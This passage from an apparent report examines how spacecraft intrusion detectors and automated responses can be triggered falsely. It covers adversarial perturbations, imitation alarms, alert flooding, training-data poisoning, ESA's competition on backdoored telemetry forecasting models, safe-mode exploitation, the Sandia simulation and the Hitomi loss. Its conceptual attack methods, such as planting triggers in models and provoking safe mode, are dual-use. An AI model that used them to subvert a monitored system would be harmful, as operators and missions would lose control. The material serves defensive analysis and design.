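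The stronger of the two attacks multiplied the prediction error by between 5 and 42 across ten subsystems. The error stayed above the threshold, so the detector labelled normal data as anomalous. The researchers then repeated the test without using the detector's internal details, by tuning the changes against a simpler substitute model and applying them to the real detector. The error still rose by a factor of between 2 and 26, so keeping a model secret gives only partial protection. After the researchers reported the problem, the detector's developers reproduced it on the deployed system, which was offline when the paper came out.

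Tariq and colleagues also attacked a second detector, using public data from two NASA missions. Its F1 score fell from 95% to 69% on telemetry from the Curiosity rover, largely because of false alarms, and from 89% to 78% on data from the SMAP soil-moisture satellite. On data from computer servers, the detector's score fell from almost 100% to 67%. A third detector, tested on synthetic data, flagged every normal sample as anomalous.

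These experiments show that a false alarm of this kind is possible, but the researchers altered recorded numbers directly. The hardest part for a real attacker would be gaining control of the sensors or the link that carries their data, and the attacker would probably need to alter many readings at once. The substitute model also needed suitable training data, which might be hard to get for a closed system. All three detectors looked for anomalies in general, and none triggered a response on board a spacecraft.

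Researchers have since tried to make such detectors more stable. *ARTA* (Hojjati and Armanfard, 2026) trains a detector alongside a second network that searches for the smallest stretches of normal data that, if altered, would most raise the anomaly score. The detector learns to keep its score low despite these changes. On a general time-series benchmark, it found anomalies more accurately than competing methods, and its accuracy fell more slowly as noise increased. Hojjati and Armanfard do not claim that it will withstand every disturbance, and a detector trained to ignore brief changes might also ignore a brief attack.

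A stronger approach gives a mathematical guarantee for each decision. Liu, Alpcan and colleagues (2026), in *Fortifying Time Series*, consider both a suppressed alarm and what they call an "availability attack", which causes a false alarm on harmless data. Their method works in four steps:

1. It adds random noise to many copies of the input.
2. The original detector scores each copy.
3. The method uses a chosen percentile of the scores as the new anomaly score.
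4. It calculates how far an attacker could change the input without moving that score across the alarm threshold.

The guarantee holds with a probability of at least 99.9% in the experiments. The method measures the size of a change with dynamic time warping, which aligns two signals in time before comparing them, so a slight delay does not count as a large difference. The tests used SMAP and Curiosity data as well as data unrelated to spaceflight. Under attack, the method's F1 score was up to 18.7% better than that of an earlier certified method.

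This would not stop every induced alarm. A clock jump of ten seconds or a completely false sensor reading may lie far outside the guaranteed range. By Liu and colleagues' formula, that range also shrinks to zero when a signal varies too much over a short period relative to the added noise. Spacecraft signals may vary that much during a manoeuvre, which is a bad time for false alarms. Scoring many noisy copies would also take computing time that a small satellite may not have.

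### Activity made to look like an attack

Attackers can also trigger a detector by imitating the attacks it is built to detect. Patton, Yurcik and Doss (2001), in *An Achilles' Heel in Signature-Based IDS*, tested this on Snort, a network intrusion detector that compares traffic with patterns from known attacks, called signatures. Their tool generated packets containing these patterns, which could set off alarms without carrying out a real attack. It reproduced almost all the signatures in Snort's rule files and could set off several hundred different alarms.

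They called this "squealing", after the pig in Snort's logo. One use they described was misdirection, in which the attacker falsifies the source of the packets so that one machine appears to be attacking another. If a system automatically blocked the apparent source, the attacker could choose what it blocked.

An intruder could also misdirect the defence inside some spacecraft. In the Core Flight System, the message channel identifies a sender by the identifier on its message, without authenticating the program that sent it. Vanlyssel and colleagues used this weakness to impersonate the star tracker. If an intruder sent obviously hostile messages under the star tracker's identifier, response software might halt the star tracker and leave the intruder running. Nobody appears to have tested this attack against an automated response.

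On the command link, an attacker without valid credentials can produce little more than failed authentication attempts. The 2019 Aerospace paper advised against reacting to such attempts on board, and the risk of deliberately triggered alarms is another reason to follow that advice. If a spacecraft responded by shutting down its command receiver, anyone with a suitable transmitter could cut it off from its operators. An attacker with stolen credentials could also trigger the detector by sending valid commands that break its rules.

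Many detection rules are public. Tinney and Bailey's indicators, available in SPARTA, cover spoofed sensor data, command flooding and abuse of safe mode. SpaceCOP has an open-source version. Each mission can keep its own thresholds private, but this does more to prevent evasion than induced alarms. An attacker has to know roughly where a threshold is to evade it, but can trip it by going far beyond any plausible limit.

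Patton and colleagues proposed two remedies. The first was to change the pattern-matching method at random, though they expected attackers to adapt. The second, which they thought more effective, was to check the context. A packet that appears to belong to a connection should follow the messages that normally open one and come from the right side of the network. A spacecraft could likewise check whether a suspicious command arrived during a scheduled contact, or whether a message that appears to be from the star tracker came through the star tracker's data port. These checks make imitation harder, but an attacker who controls the real device can supply much of the context too.

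### Too many alerts

A large number of induced alarms can hide a real attack. In 2001, a tool called Stick could generate 450 imitation attacks in two seconds, according to Patton and colleagues. Operators who received 450 alerts at the start of a ten-minute pass would have 1.3 seconds to read each one. Spacecraft alerts also compete for downlink time and storage. An older set of requirements in SPARTA calls for enough space to hold a week of security records, with warnings when the store is 95%, 99% and 100% full. An attacker who filled the store early could make the spacecraft lose records of the real attack.

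In a slower version, the attacker repeats some harmless activity until the operators investigate it, decide it is a false alarm and filter it out. The attacker then uses the same activity for a real attack. Patton and colleagues called this "target conditioning". Software that adjusts its own rules after operators dismiss an alert could be conditioned the same way.

If response software restarts a computer after each alarm, an attacker can keep that computer restarting. If it stops responding after a set number of alarms, the attacker can reach that limit with decoys before starting the real attack. Grouping related alerts reduces the number of responses, but it can also put a real attack in the same group as the decoys.

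An extra check before any disruptive action can reduce the damage. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which concerns networks on Earth, proves that under normal conditions such a check cannot increase the rate of disruptive responses to false alarms. It also warns that this result gives no worst-case guarantee if an attacker manipulates the telemetry or poisons the system's training.

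### Tampering with what the detector learned

An attacker could act long before an alarm by changing a detector's training data, which can change what the detector treats as normal. Patton and colleagues listed this as "statistical poisoning" in 2001.

Most work on poisoning a detector's training data deals with making the detector miss attacks. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026), for example, considers an attacker who contaminates the training data, but never touches the finished detector, so that it accepts malicious behaviour as normal. Poisoning should also be able to cause false alarms. If someone removed records of engine burns from the training archive, the detector would be more likely to raise an alarm at the next burn.

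A more precise method is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a model shows when it receives a particular input, called the trigger. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 competition on the data science site Kaggle in which the European Space Agency (ESA) tested how well people could find backdoors. The organisers used three channels of real telemetry from 14 years of one ESA mission. They trained a clean model to forecast the next 400 readings, or almost three days, from the previous 400. The agency's operations centre is considering using the same type of model in missions.

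The organisers then made 45 altered versions of the model. They retrained 44 of them on data that contained a hidden pattern, or trigger, 75 readings long (about 12 hours of telemetry), and kept one without a trigger as a control. The poisoned part made up only one-thirtieth of the original data. When the trigger appeared in its input, a poisoned model repeated it in its forecast. Otherwise it behaved almost exactly like the clean model, so ordinary performance checks would be unlikely to reveal the change.

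Many detectors compare each reading with a forecast and raise an alarm when the two differ. If the trigger makes the model predict an event that never comes, the mismatch could cause a false alarm on a healthy spacecraft. Kotowski and colleagues warn that an attacker could make a model predict repeated manoeuvres or other events, and that in the worst case the spacecraft could enter "a repeated safemode cycle". The competition did not test that outcome, because its models only made forecasts and no response software acted on them.

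The 217 teams had to work out each trigger without seeing the poisoned data. They had the altered models, the clean model and the clean telemetry, and the organisers later shared a method of their own. The score was the average error as a fraction of the trigger's range, so lower was better:

| Submission | Error |
|---|---|
| Blank answer for every trigger | 0.173 |
| Organisers' own method | 0.150 |
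| Second place | 0.051 |
| Winner | 0.044 |

Half the teams did better than a blank answer. The winner's reconstructions were close to the real triggers, but the method took more than 13 hours to process the 45 models. The teams also knew the trigger's length and that the model would copy it, whereas an engineer checking a real model would know neither. Real backdoors could be harder to find because one model might have several triggers or respond in a more complicated way.

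The attacker first needs access to the data or the model, and the trigger has to appear later. Making it appear might require control of a sensor, unless the spacecraft produces the trigger pattern in normal operation. Operators retrain these models regularly as conditions change, which gives attackers repeated chances to tamper with them. Kotowski and colleagues add that new command sequences or gradual changes in the data can look like poisoning, so a strange response in a model does not prove that somebody planted it.

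### Safe mode as the attacker's goal

Some attackers would only need to force a spacecraft into safe mode, because that stops the mission. On some designs, safe mode would also make a further attack easier. SPARTA's *Exploit Reduced Protections During Safe-Mode* (2022) describes how authentication, protection against replayed messages, and limits on command size and rate may be weaker in safe mode. The spacecraft may also accept emergency commands or listen through a different receiver.

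Safe mode can also hide an intruder, because operators expect unusual commands, software loads and settings changes during a recovery, and the spacecraft may be sending less telemetry than usual. SPARTA's *Subvert Protections via Safe-Mode* (2022) says an attacker can wait for this state or cause it. If the automated response to an alarm is to enter safe mode, an attacker could therefore trigger an alarm as the first step of a longer attack.

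An attacker's gain from triggering safe mode depends on the spacecraft's design. If safe mode turns off authentication, an attacker with no credentials could gain control. If authentication stays on, the same attacker can cause only an outage. An attacker who already has credentials may benefit in either case from safe mode's looser limits and the confusion it causes.

SPARTA recommends that safe mode keep a minimum set of security checks, and that entering it never be enough to turn off encryption or authentication. It also recommends that the spacecraft avoid obvious changes in its transmissions that would tell an attacker it has entered safe mode. For every automatic fault response or cyber-response, designers should ask whether an attacker could cause it on purpose and whether the resulting state would help the attacker.

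Cyber-safe mode addresses the loss of protection, but not the outage. One SPARTA requirement is that a spacecraft enter this mode when it detects conditions that threaten it. An attacker who can fake those conditions convincingly can still stop the mission, even if they cannot take control afterwards. SPARTA's older requirements call for trying other safe countermeasures first, which would make an outage harder to cause if those countermeasures worked.

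### When the attacker has easier options

An attacker who can provoke the defence may have simpler ways to do harm. In *SpyChain* (2025), malicious hardware components in the NOS3 simulator escaped detection during testing, then leaked telemetry, disrupted operations and overloaded the system directly, without needing to provoke a defence. An attacker who holds valid credentials and can send any command could likewise order the spacecraft to shut down a unit.

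An attacker who can already damage the target directly gains little by provoking the defence. Provocation is more useful to someone outside the spacecraft who can forge a navigation signal but cannot log in or send commands. That person might disturb the clock on a spacecraft with no automated response, but might cause a shutdown on one whose automated response is badly designed.

Provoking the defence can give an attacker abilities that the component they control lacks. Response software must be able to halt programs or restart computers, which a camera or temperature sensor usually cannot do. An attacker who controls only such a sensor can still cause a restart if its false data triggers one. Better protection against direct attacks can make this indirect route more attractive, because it may be the only one left.

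Other attackers may have had access only briefly. Someone at a supplier, for example, could poison a model before launch and lose contact with the spacecraft afterwards. An attacker might also prefer to provoke a shutdown because it looks like a malfunction, and operators who blame a faulty sensor may not look for an intruder.

Authenticating messages between onboard units would prevent some impersonation, and Vanlyssel and colleagues recommend authenticated telemetry among other measures. But they point out that small satellites have too little power and computing capacity to authenticate every message. Authentication also proves only which unit sent a reading, so a compromised sensor could still send false readings that pass authentication.

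## What each automatic action does and what it can break

Most of the harm from a wrong alarm comes from the action that follows it. Bailey and Tinney order the possible actions as log, alert, collect, restrict, isolate, and recover. The first three gather and send information. The other three interfere with the spacecraft, and if the alarm is false, the mission loses the work the spacecraft would otherwise have done.

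Nobody seems to have published data on the harm a false cyber-response does to a working satellite. The closest evidence comes from ordinary safe-mode events, guidance for designers and a simulator at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre. For several actions in the table, no measurements exist, so the harms listed are inferred from how spacecraft work.

| Action | What it does | Cost if the alarm is false | Worst moment | Can the ground undo it? |
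|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log and report | Stores a record and sends it at the next contact | Storage, downlink and operators' time | During a recovery, when all three are short | Yes, except for older records it has overwritten |
| Reject one command | Discards a command before it runs | The work the command would have done | Engine burn or orbit insertion | Yes, by resending it, unless the moment has passed |
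| Restrict a command source | Refuses everything from one station, link or onboard program | Every function that depends on that source | An emergency with only one station in reach | Only through a source the spacecraft still accepts |
| Change or revoke keys | Stops accepting commands that use the old key | Possibly all control of the spacecraft | Before a manoeuvre or collision warning | Only with a key the spacecraft still accepts |
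| Stop a process | Ends one program | That program's function, such as pointing | Engine burn or eclipse | Usually, by starting it again |
| Restart a unit | Turns a computer or device off and on | Minutes of outage and the data in its memory | Engine burn or flyby | The outage usually ends by itself, but the data are gone |
| Switch to the backup computer | Hands control to the spare | An outage, lost logs and doubt about the first computer | Orbit insertion | Usually, if the first computer still works |
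| Reload software | Overwrites programs with a stored copy | An outage and any later patches | After engineers have patched around a failed part | Yes, but a new upload may take many contacts |
| Enter safe mode | Stops the mission and keeps the spacecraft alive | Hours or days of service | Orbit insertion, flyby or a public emergency | Yes, if power, pointing and the command link hold |

The table orders the actions roughly by how disruptive they are, not by how hard they are to repair. For example, changing a key interrupts nothing at first but may be the only action the ground can never reverse.

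### Refusing commands

Refusing a command is the mildest action that changes what the spacecraft does. If the software wrongly refuses a command to photograph a city, the operator loses one picture and can request it again on a later orbit.

Refusing one command out of a group is riskier. Suppose operators send a sequence that opens a thruster valve and closes it 20 seconds later. If the detector flags only the closing command and the software refuses it, the thruster keeps firing until some other limit stops it. If the software held back the whole sequence before the first command ran, the spacecraft would miss one manoeuvre. Bailey and colleagues proposed quarantining command sequences, which is safer for paired commands like these than refusing only one of them.

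Refusing a command at the wrong moment can do permanent harm, even though the command is easy to resend. During orbit insertion, for example, a spacecraft has to fire its engine near its closest approach to a planet so that it slows down enough for the planet's gravity to capture it. If onboard software refuses the command to start the engine, the spacecraft flies past. At Mars, news of the refusal takes at least three minutes to reach Earth, and a new command takes as long to travel back, so it would arrive at least six minutes late.

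Restricting a source means refusing everything that comes from it. If that source is a ground station, an operator with a dozen stations can lose it without much trouble, but an operator with only one loses control of the spacecraft until the restriction ends. Mistakenly blocking the onboard pointing program would leave the reaction wheels without instructions.

### Locking out the operator

A spacecraft with a protected command link checks each command with its current secret key and discards the command if the check fails. SPARTA warns that attackers may replace the keys on board, which leaves the operators unable to command the spacecraft. Defensive software could cause the same lockout if it suspected that a key had been stolen and switched to one that the ground did not have.

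Operators normally install a new key by sending it over the command link, protected by a key that the spacecraft already accepts. If no such key remains, the spacecraft rejects every command, including an order to restore the old key. It may keep sending telemetry, but operators could not steer it away from a collision, even if it were otherwise healthy.

An emergency mode that accepts unauthenticated commands would let locked-out operators back in, but it would also let attackers in, and SPARTA advises against it. A mission that follows this advice and lets software revoke keys needs a reserve key that the automatic response cannot revoke.

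Software can lock operators out without changing a key, for example by switching off the only working receiver or blocking the only ground station in use. Many links number their commands so that the spacecraft can reject recorded copies of old ones. If a switch to other equipment left the spacecraft expecting a higher number than the ground was sending, it would reject genuine commands as copies. Operators could fix this by raising their own number once they had worked out the cause. According to SPARTA, some designs reset the numbering in safe mode to make the spacecraft easier to command, but that can also let the spacecraft accept old recordings again.

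### Restart loops

Stopping a program or restarting a computer is routine in fault management, and a single false restart usually interrupts operations for a few minutes. But if the restart doesn't fix the cause of the alarm, such as a stuck sensor or a rule with the wrong limit, the software raises the alarm and restarts the computer again.

Suppose a restart takes two minutes and the alarm returns one minute after the computer comes back. The computer then works for one minute in every three. In a ten-minute ground contact, operators get three or four separate minutes to upload a correction, and each restart may destroy a half-finished upload.

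A restart can also trigger another alarm, because it produces some of the signs that detectors such as SpaceCOP monitor. If software restarted a computer whenever an unexpected process appeared, and treated normal start-up processes as unexpected, one false alarm could start a loop of restarts with no outside cause.

After a few failed restarts, many designs escape the loop by taking a stronger action, such as switching to the backup computer. This helps if the first computer is broken, but if the detection rule is wrong, the backup probably runs the same rule on the same sensor data and raises the same alarm, and the software moves on to safe mode. One wrong rule can therefore take a healthy spacecraft through all these responses in a few minutes.

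### Switching computers and reloading software

Switching to the backup computer (a side-swap) can destroy the evidence about the alarm. Bailey and colleagues noted that older spacecraft often record too little to explain an anomaly, especially one that occurs between ground contacts when a side-swap loses the data. Without those records, operators may be unable to show that the alarm was false. They then have to treat the first computer as compromised, and the spacecraft flies without a trusted spare until they have checked it. Under SPARTA's definition, an onboard detection and prevention system should preserve evidence for people on the ground.

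Reloading software replaces the running programs with a stored copy. For cyber-safe mode, SPARTA's *Complete compromise or corruption of running state* requires a copy that nobody can modify, held in memory with hardware-based controls. Another part of the same page allows updates through a separately authorised process that keeps a recoverable trusted version. An unchangeable copy protects better against an intruder, but it becomes outdated. If engineers patched the flight software in the fifth year to ignore a failed temperature sensor, the launch version would use that sensor's readings again. Reloading it after a false alarm could bring back a fault that the operators had already solved.

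The age of the copy matters less if the spacecraft uses it only to survive and communicate with the ground. Operators can then reload the newer software, though the upload may take many contacts on a slow link.

### Losing pointing and power

Halting the wrong unit can make a spacecraft lose its pointing and then its power. If response software halts the star tracker or the program that controls the reaction wheels, nothing corrects the slow turn caused by sunlight and traces of air pushing on the spacecraft. The solar panels turn away from the Sun, producing about half their power at 60 degrees off and none at 90. The batteries then power the spacecraft until they run flat.

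Safe mode is meant to break this chain, but it needs sensors and a way to turn the spacecraft to keep the solar panels pointed at the Sun. If the automated response has just halted a wheel or a star tracker, safe mode has less working hardware than its designers assumed.

A satellite that loses its pointing has less time to recover in eclipse than in full sunlight with full batteries. In low orbit, a satellite can spend about 35 minutes of each orbit in the Earth's shadow, running on its batteries. If it loses its pointing as it enters the shadow, it comes out with the batteries partly drained and the solar panels facing the wrong way.

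Repeated responses can do this damage even when each one is supposed to be safe. In 1998, errors in new command sequences repeatedly sent the solar observatory SOHO into safe mode, and its pointing grew less stable until the operators lost contact (ASK Magazine, 2013).

### What safe mode costs

An ordinary safe-mode outage can last for hours. On 26 July 2026, a reaction wheel powered off on SOLAR-1, a satellite that the US weather agency NOAA uses to monitor the Sun and the solar wind. The spacecraft put itself into safe hold, another name for safe mode, and users lost all of its data for 9 hours and 31 minutes, according to NOAA's *SOLAR-1 in Safe Hold* (2026).

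It took operators seven and a half hours to get the wheel working again. In the last two hours, they returned the spacecraft to service. They ran a manoeuvre to unload the momentum stored in the wheels, restored normal pointing, turned on the high-rate radio, and then brought back the four instruments one at a time. A false cyber alarm that forced the same safe hold would require much of this return-to-service work, even with nothing to repair.

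Recoveries take longer in deep space. *Exploration of Safing Event Models for Interplanetary Spacecraft* (Pujari, Imken and Lightsey, 2019) models how often spacecraft enter safe mode and how long they stay there, using 240 safe-mode entries from 21 interplanetary spacecraft. For its test cases, the model predicted mean recovery times of about 40 to 130 hours, with wide uncertainty. The outage includes the wait until a scheduled contact reveals the problem, the investigation and repair, other human delays, and the time a command takes to reach the spacecraft.

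A false alarm would shorten the repair but not the wait or the signal's travel time. It might lengthen the investigation, because engineers can often identify a broken part from its telemetry but must rule out many possibilities to show that no intruder is on board.

An older SPARTA requirement looks much stricter. Under *Not being able to recover from cyberattack*, a spacecraft must return from cyber-safe mode to mission operations within 20 minutes. The 20 minutes probably exclude the investigation, because the accompanying guidance starts after the threat has been dealt with. The comparable part of SOLAR-1's recovery took two hours.

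In the earlier illustration, a detector that misfires on one check in 10,000 raises about 53 false alarms a year. If each one caused an outage as long as SOLAR-1's, the satellite would be out of service for about three weeks a year. At one misfire in a million checks, it would be out of service for about five hours a year.

Averages understate the harm a badly timed response can do. SatNews (2025) reported that NASA's Juno spacecraft entered safe mode twice during a flyby of Jupiter on 4 April 2025. The first entry came about an hour before closest approach, and the instruments stayed off for the rest of the flyby, as designed. Controllers regained a high-rate link but could not repeat the flyby.

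Safe mode can also interrupt long engine burns. Some spacecraft use electric engines that push very gently and have to run for weeks or months. Pujari and colleagues studied a proposed Mars orbiter of this kind, which would lose an hour of thrust for every hour in safe mode. One interruption may be tolerable if the mission planned some slack, but frequent ones can lengthen the journey and use up its margins. Their dataset leaves out cascades, in which one safe-mode entry leads to another, so it is of little use for predicting what a restart loop or a persistent false rule would do.

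The worst time to interrupt a service people depend on may be unrelated to the spacecraft's own state. Nine hours without solar wind data is an inconvenience on a quiet day but a serious gap during a solar storm. An outage on a communications satellite is likewise more serious during an earthquake. An onboard detector has no information about demand on the ground unless someone sends it.

### One false rule on every satellite

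Operators of large fleets can tolerate scattered failures. Suppose each of 100 satellites has a false safe mode about once every two years, lasting as long as SOLAR-1's. At least one satellite would be out of service about 5% of the time, but rarely more than one at once, so users might not notice.

This reassurance depends on the false alarms being independent. Satellites of one design usually run the same software and rules. If a faulty rule reacts to something they all experience, such as a date the clock software mishandles or an error in a shared navigation signal, they may all respond within minutes or over a single orbit. Bailey and colleagues warned that a cyber vulnerability shared by every satellite in a constellation could make the whole constellation unreliable. A faulty defence rule is the same kind of vulnerability, and it can cause harm without an attacker.

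Extra satellites of the same design protect poorly against an automatic response that triggers across the whole fleet at once. SPARTA calls adding such satellites proliferation and attributes its benefit mainly to extra capacity, not to differences in design. It lists diversification, in which different kinds of system provide the same service, as a separate measure. GPS receivers generally need signals from at least four healthy satellites to fix a position. Losing one satellite seldom affects them, but a simultaneous response across the fleet would.

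Satellites of different designs can share a detector, such as SpaceCOP or the software-only Silent Shield. If either product were to act on its alarms, one faulty update could affect satellites from several manufacturers at once.

Recovering a fleet would also take longer than recovering one satellite. The last stage of SOLAR-1's recovery took two hours. If operators needed that long for each satellite and worked on one at a time, recovering a fleet of 100 would take more than eight days. Larger teams and automated procedures would shorten this, but the number of ground antennas would still limit the speed of recovery.

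SPARTA describes how an intruder on one satellite could use its links to attack neighbouring satellites, so cutting off a suspicious neighbour is a natural defence. But if a false rule made every satellite cut off its neighbours, those out of sight of a ground station would lose contact with operators until they next passed over one.

### The Sandia experiment

Real safe-mode events show the harm from one action, but not how it compares with the alternatives. A Sandia simulation compares several actions, although only as responses to a real attack. *Emulation Platform for Evaluating the Resilience of Space Systems Against Ground Station Attacks* (Umbenhower and Sahakian, 2021) describes the additions made to NOS3, the NASA simulator that the Aerospace team also used for SpaceCOP, including a more detailed camera and four defences: command verification, a camera reboot, safe mode and a way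 to reload the command table.

The simulated satellite was scheduled to take images from time 100 to time 400 on the experiment's clock. At time 200, an attack from the ground inserted commands into the satellite's command table and changed the camera's settings. Umbenhower and Sahakian tried four strategies, then repeated each with an extra step in which the satellite reloaded the table from a backup on the next orbit and tried the imaging again.

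| Strategy | Score alone | Score with table reload and retry |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.583 | 0.033 |
| Verify commands | 0.912 | 0.720 |
| Reboot the camera after detecting the attack | 0.511 | 0.706 |
| Enter safe mode after detecting the attack | 0.498 | 0.713 |

Rebooting and safe mode both scored slightly worse than doing nothing, even though the alarm had correctly detected an attack. Verification scored best by a wide margin. It was already on when the attack came, and it left the camera working.

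The score combines the amount of good data, the satellite's location and the time the experiment took. Sandia's RevRun software calculates it by comparing each run with a clean one. Umbenhower and Sahakian show the formulas without explaining them, but two other Sandia documents help explain them. *A Cyber-Physical Experimentation Platform for Resilience Analysis* (Thorpe, Fasano and colleagues, 2022) describes a version of RevRun for industrial control systems. One of its metrics adds up the difference between an attacked run and a normal one over time. RevRun then rescales the results so that 1 means no loss of function and 0 means the worst loss among the experiments compared. Analysts choose the weights for the final average.

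Umbenhower and Sahakian cite Jacobs, Hossain-McKenzie and Vugrin (2018), *Cyber Resilience in Control Systems*, for their metrics. That work measured the harm to a simulated power grid and, separately, the effort its controller spent on recovery. With very noisy signals, the harm was only 0.011 but the effort was 0.297, so the grid ran almost normally while its controller worked much harder. A defence can likewise protect the mission and still take a lot of effort.

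The attack came a third of the way through the imaging period, so if the camera worked at a steady rate, about a third of the images were good in the runs that did nothing, rebooted or entered safe mode. Those runs still scored between 0.498 and 0.583, so a satellite score of 0.5 does not mean that half the images survived. The plots of good data group the three runs together, so the differences between their scores must come largely from the other two measures. The unprotected camera also kept producing as many bytes as in the clean run, so someone who watched only the volume of data would not have noticed a problem.

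The 0.033 is harder to interpret, and the slides do not explain it. If the satellite scores work as Thorpe and colleagues describe, it means that this run came close to the worst result on the combined measures, not that 3.3% of the data survived. The extra orbit cannot fully explain the low score, because the other three strategies also took one and scored above 0.7. Those three also collected as much good data as the clean run, while the do-nothing run with a retry is on a separate line in the plot.

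Reloading the table may have corrected the stored commands but left the camera with the attacker's settings, in which case the satellite would have spent a second orbit taking bad images. This would explain the lost time and data, but not why the run's good data differed from that of the runs without a retry. Verification would have kept the attacker's settings out, and a reboot or safe mode might have cleared them. If this explanation is right, a response that repairs the software also has to reset the equipment the software controls.

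The same project had ranked the actions differently in an earlier test. Galiardi, Thorpe and colleagues (2020), in *AIRSS*, describe plans for an onboard response engine that would identify an attack and pick the best countermeasure. Eight specialists had listed 21 attacks and 13 countermeasures. In a first trial, with one attack on the camera's shutter, command verification scored 0.846, rebooting the camera 0.601 and doing nothing 0.487. Entering safe mode and trying again on the next orbit scored worst, at 0.238. In 2021, rebooting scored below doing nothing, and safe mode with a retry, which now included a table reload, scored well above it.

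Only verification came first in both tests. The scores from the two tests are not directly comparable, because the attacks differed and the measures may have too. An engine that chose its response from such scores would need to recognise the attack correctly and have a score for that attack in the spacecraft's current situation. SPARTA has a related rule that a trusted safety mechanism must limit the choices of software that learns its responses by trial and error.

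The 2021 experiment tested a narrow case. Umbenhower and Sahakian call the attack notional and use it only as an illustration. It affected one camera and threatened neither power nor pointing, so doing nothing was a fairly safe choice. Doing nothing against an attack that kept a thruster firing might lose the satellite. The experiment also had no ground operators to investigate an alarm. Safe mode lasted one orbit at most in the runs that tried again, whereas an outage like SOLAR-1's would last about six low orbits.

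The alarm was also correct every time, so the experiment measured the effects of responding to a real attack but not to a false alarm. Doing nothing would compare even better in a false alarm, because the satellite would repeat the clean run and take all its images. A reboot or safe mode at time 200 would probably have prevented it from taking the remaining two-thirds of them on that orbit, because in the attacked runs the satellite collected no more good data with either response than it did by doing nothing. Verification would have done no harm unless it rejected a change that the operators wanted.

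## Accidents in which an automatic safeguard acted on wrong information

The Sandia simulation gave its defences only correct alarms. The best evidence of what happens when a real spacecraft responds automatically to wrong information comes from accidents in ordinary flight. The cases below were triggered by faults or misread sensors, and none involved an attacker. They are better documented than anything in cyber-response because investigators had telemetry, software and sometimes wreckage to work from.

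### The loss of Hitomi

Hitomi, a Japanese X-ray telescope, broke apart in orbit on 26 March 2016, 38 days after launch. The *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) from Japan's space agency, JAXA, reconstructs the accident from telemetry and simulations. Hitomi was out of contact when the trouble began, so the report's account of the first minutes is partly an estimate. Times below are in Japan Standard Time.

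Hitomi used a gyroscope unit and a star tracker to work out where it was pointing. The gyroscope unit measured rotation continuously, but with a small error that added up over time. The star tracker used the positions of stars to give a more accurate direction, but less often. The software compared the two, estimated the gyroscope's error and subtracted it.

At 03:01 Hitomi began a planned turn towards a distant galaxy. The Japanese ground station lost contact at 03:13, nine minutes before the turn was due to end. The Earth then blocked the star tracker's view until about 04:00. At about 04:10 the tracker locked onto some stars, and the software restarted its estimate of the gyroscope's error. JAXA had tuned the estimate to react strongly to new data after a restart, so that observations could resume quickly. The estimate therefore jumped to a high value, as it had after earlier turns, and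 continued star tracker readings should have brought it down again. This time the tracker lost its lock almost immediately, probably because too few bright stars were in view, and the estimate stuck at 21.7 degrees an hour.

The star tracker was working again by 04:14, but the software rejected its correct readings from then on. To filter out noise, the software ignored any reading that differed from its own calculation by more than one degree. The error in that calculation was growing by 21.7 degrees an hour, so it passed one degree in under three minutes.

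Hitomi was holding still, but its software calculated that it was rotating. The reaction wheels acted to cancel this rotation and so made the spacecraft rotate at about 21.7 degrees an hour, or one full turn in more than 16 hours. The immediate danger was small, but the solar panels were turning away from the Sun.

The wheels were also approaching their momentum limit. A satellite in low orbit usually sheds the momentum stored in its wheels with magnetic torquers, electromagnets that push against the Earth's magnetic field. Hitomi's software made them push in the wrong direction, so momentum built up instead. During a contact between 09:52 and 10:04, telemetry showed 112 newton-metre-seconds in the wheels, against a limit of 120.

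JAXA estimates that the wheels reached the limit between 10:06 and 10:10. The software then switched, as designed, to a safe mode that steers with thrusters. Hitomi should have stopped rotating, found the Sun and settled into a slow roll with its panels facing it, but the thrusters made the spacecraft spin faster.

The cause was an error in a table that set how long each of four thrusters should fire to produce a given push. Engineers had replaced the table on 28 February, after the satellite extended a long boom, which changed its balance. One software tool calculated the table and another prepared it for upload. The second tool needed positive numbers where the first produced negative ones, so the operator had to convert them by hand. The operator was doing this for the first time, without a manual, and left six values negative.

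In JAXA's simplified example, the software commands a push in the negative direction around one axis. With the faulty table, two thrusters get a firing time of minus 100 and the other two get zero. To save fuel, the software then subtracts the smallest of the four values from all of them. The two negative values become zero and the two zeros become 100. The wrong pair therefore fires and pushes in the positive direction, which would speed up a positive spin that the software was trying to slow.

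Hitomi broke up at about 10:37. JAXA calculated that the bases of the solar panels would fail at about 150 degrees a second, or 25 turns a minute. In about half an hour, the safe mode had turned a barely noticeable rotation into a spin fast enough to tear off both panels and the boom.

At each step, a fairly simple check could have stopped the accident:

| Time on 26 March | What went wrong | What could have stopped it |
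|---|---|---|
| About 04:10 | The error estimate stuck at a high value | Tuning the star tracker first, or using the second one |
| From 04:14 | The software kept rejecting correct readings | A limit on how long it could ignore the tracker |
| 04:10 to 10:04 | Hitomi turned away from the Sun and no alarm went off | Comparing the calculated direction with a Sun sensor or with the power from the panels |
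| 05:49, 07:31 and 09:52 | Telemetry showed a wrong attitude and operators did not act | Clear instructions for staff on what to look for |
| After 10:06 | Safe mode fired the wrong thrusters | Running the new table through a simulator before upload |

Some of these checks were left out deliberately. Hitomi had a Sun sensor, but it measured angles accurately only over a 20-degree field, and normal observations could tilt the satellite up to 30 degrees from the Sun. Designers feared that relying on the sensor would cause unnecessary safe modes, and the project wanted to protect observing time, so they used the software's own calculation of the Sun's direction instead. That calculation contained the error it was supposed to catch, so the software did not raise an alarm.

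An alarm based on the true Sun angle would have gone off early, because Hitomi would have passed 30 degrees within three hours at most, long before its reaction wheels reached their momentum limit. JAXA's example of a proper response is a different safe mode that still uses the wheels. It would have switched to the backup computer and cleared the bad estimate. The magnetic torquers could then have worked normally, and Hitomi would not have needed its thrusters.

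Operators also had nearly five hours between the first telemetry that showed a problem and the break-up. The designers had discussed an automatic alarm for when the software kept ignoring a star tracker's readings, but they decided that people on the ground could watch for this. They then gave the operators too little instruction to do it. Overseas stations contacted Hitomi that morning to measure its distance, but nobody used the contacts to check on its health. The star tracker had also malfunctioned 19 times since launch, and JAXA had not found and fixed the cause.

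The faulty thruster table had been on board for 27 days, but normal operations did not reveal the mistake. The support company never ran the simulation that would have. One operator asked another orally to run it but did not make clear that the new table needed checking, and JAXA ordered the upload without confirming the result. An error could go unnoticed in the same way in any automated response that is seldom used, including one meant for cyberattacks.

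### Two Mars landers

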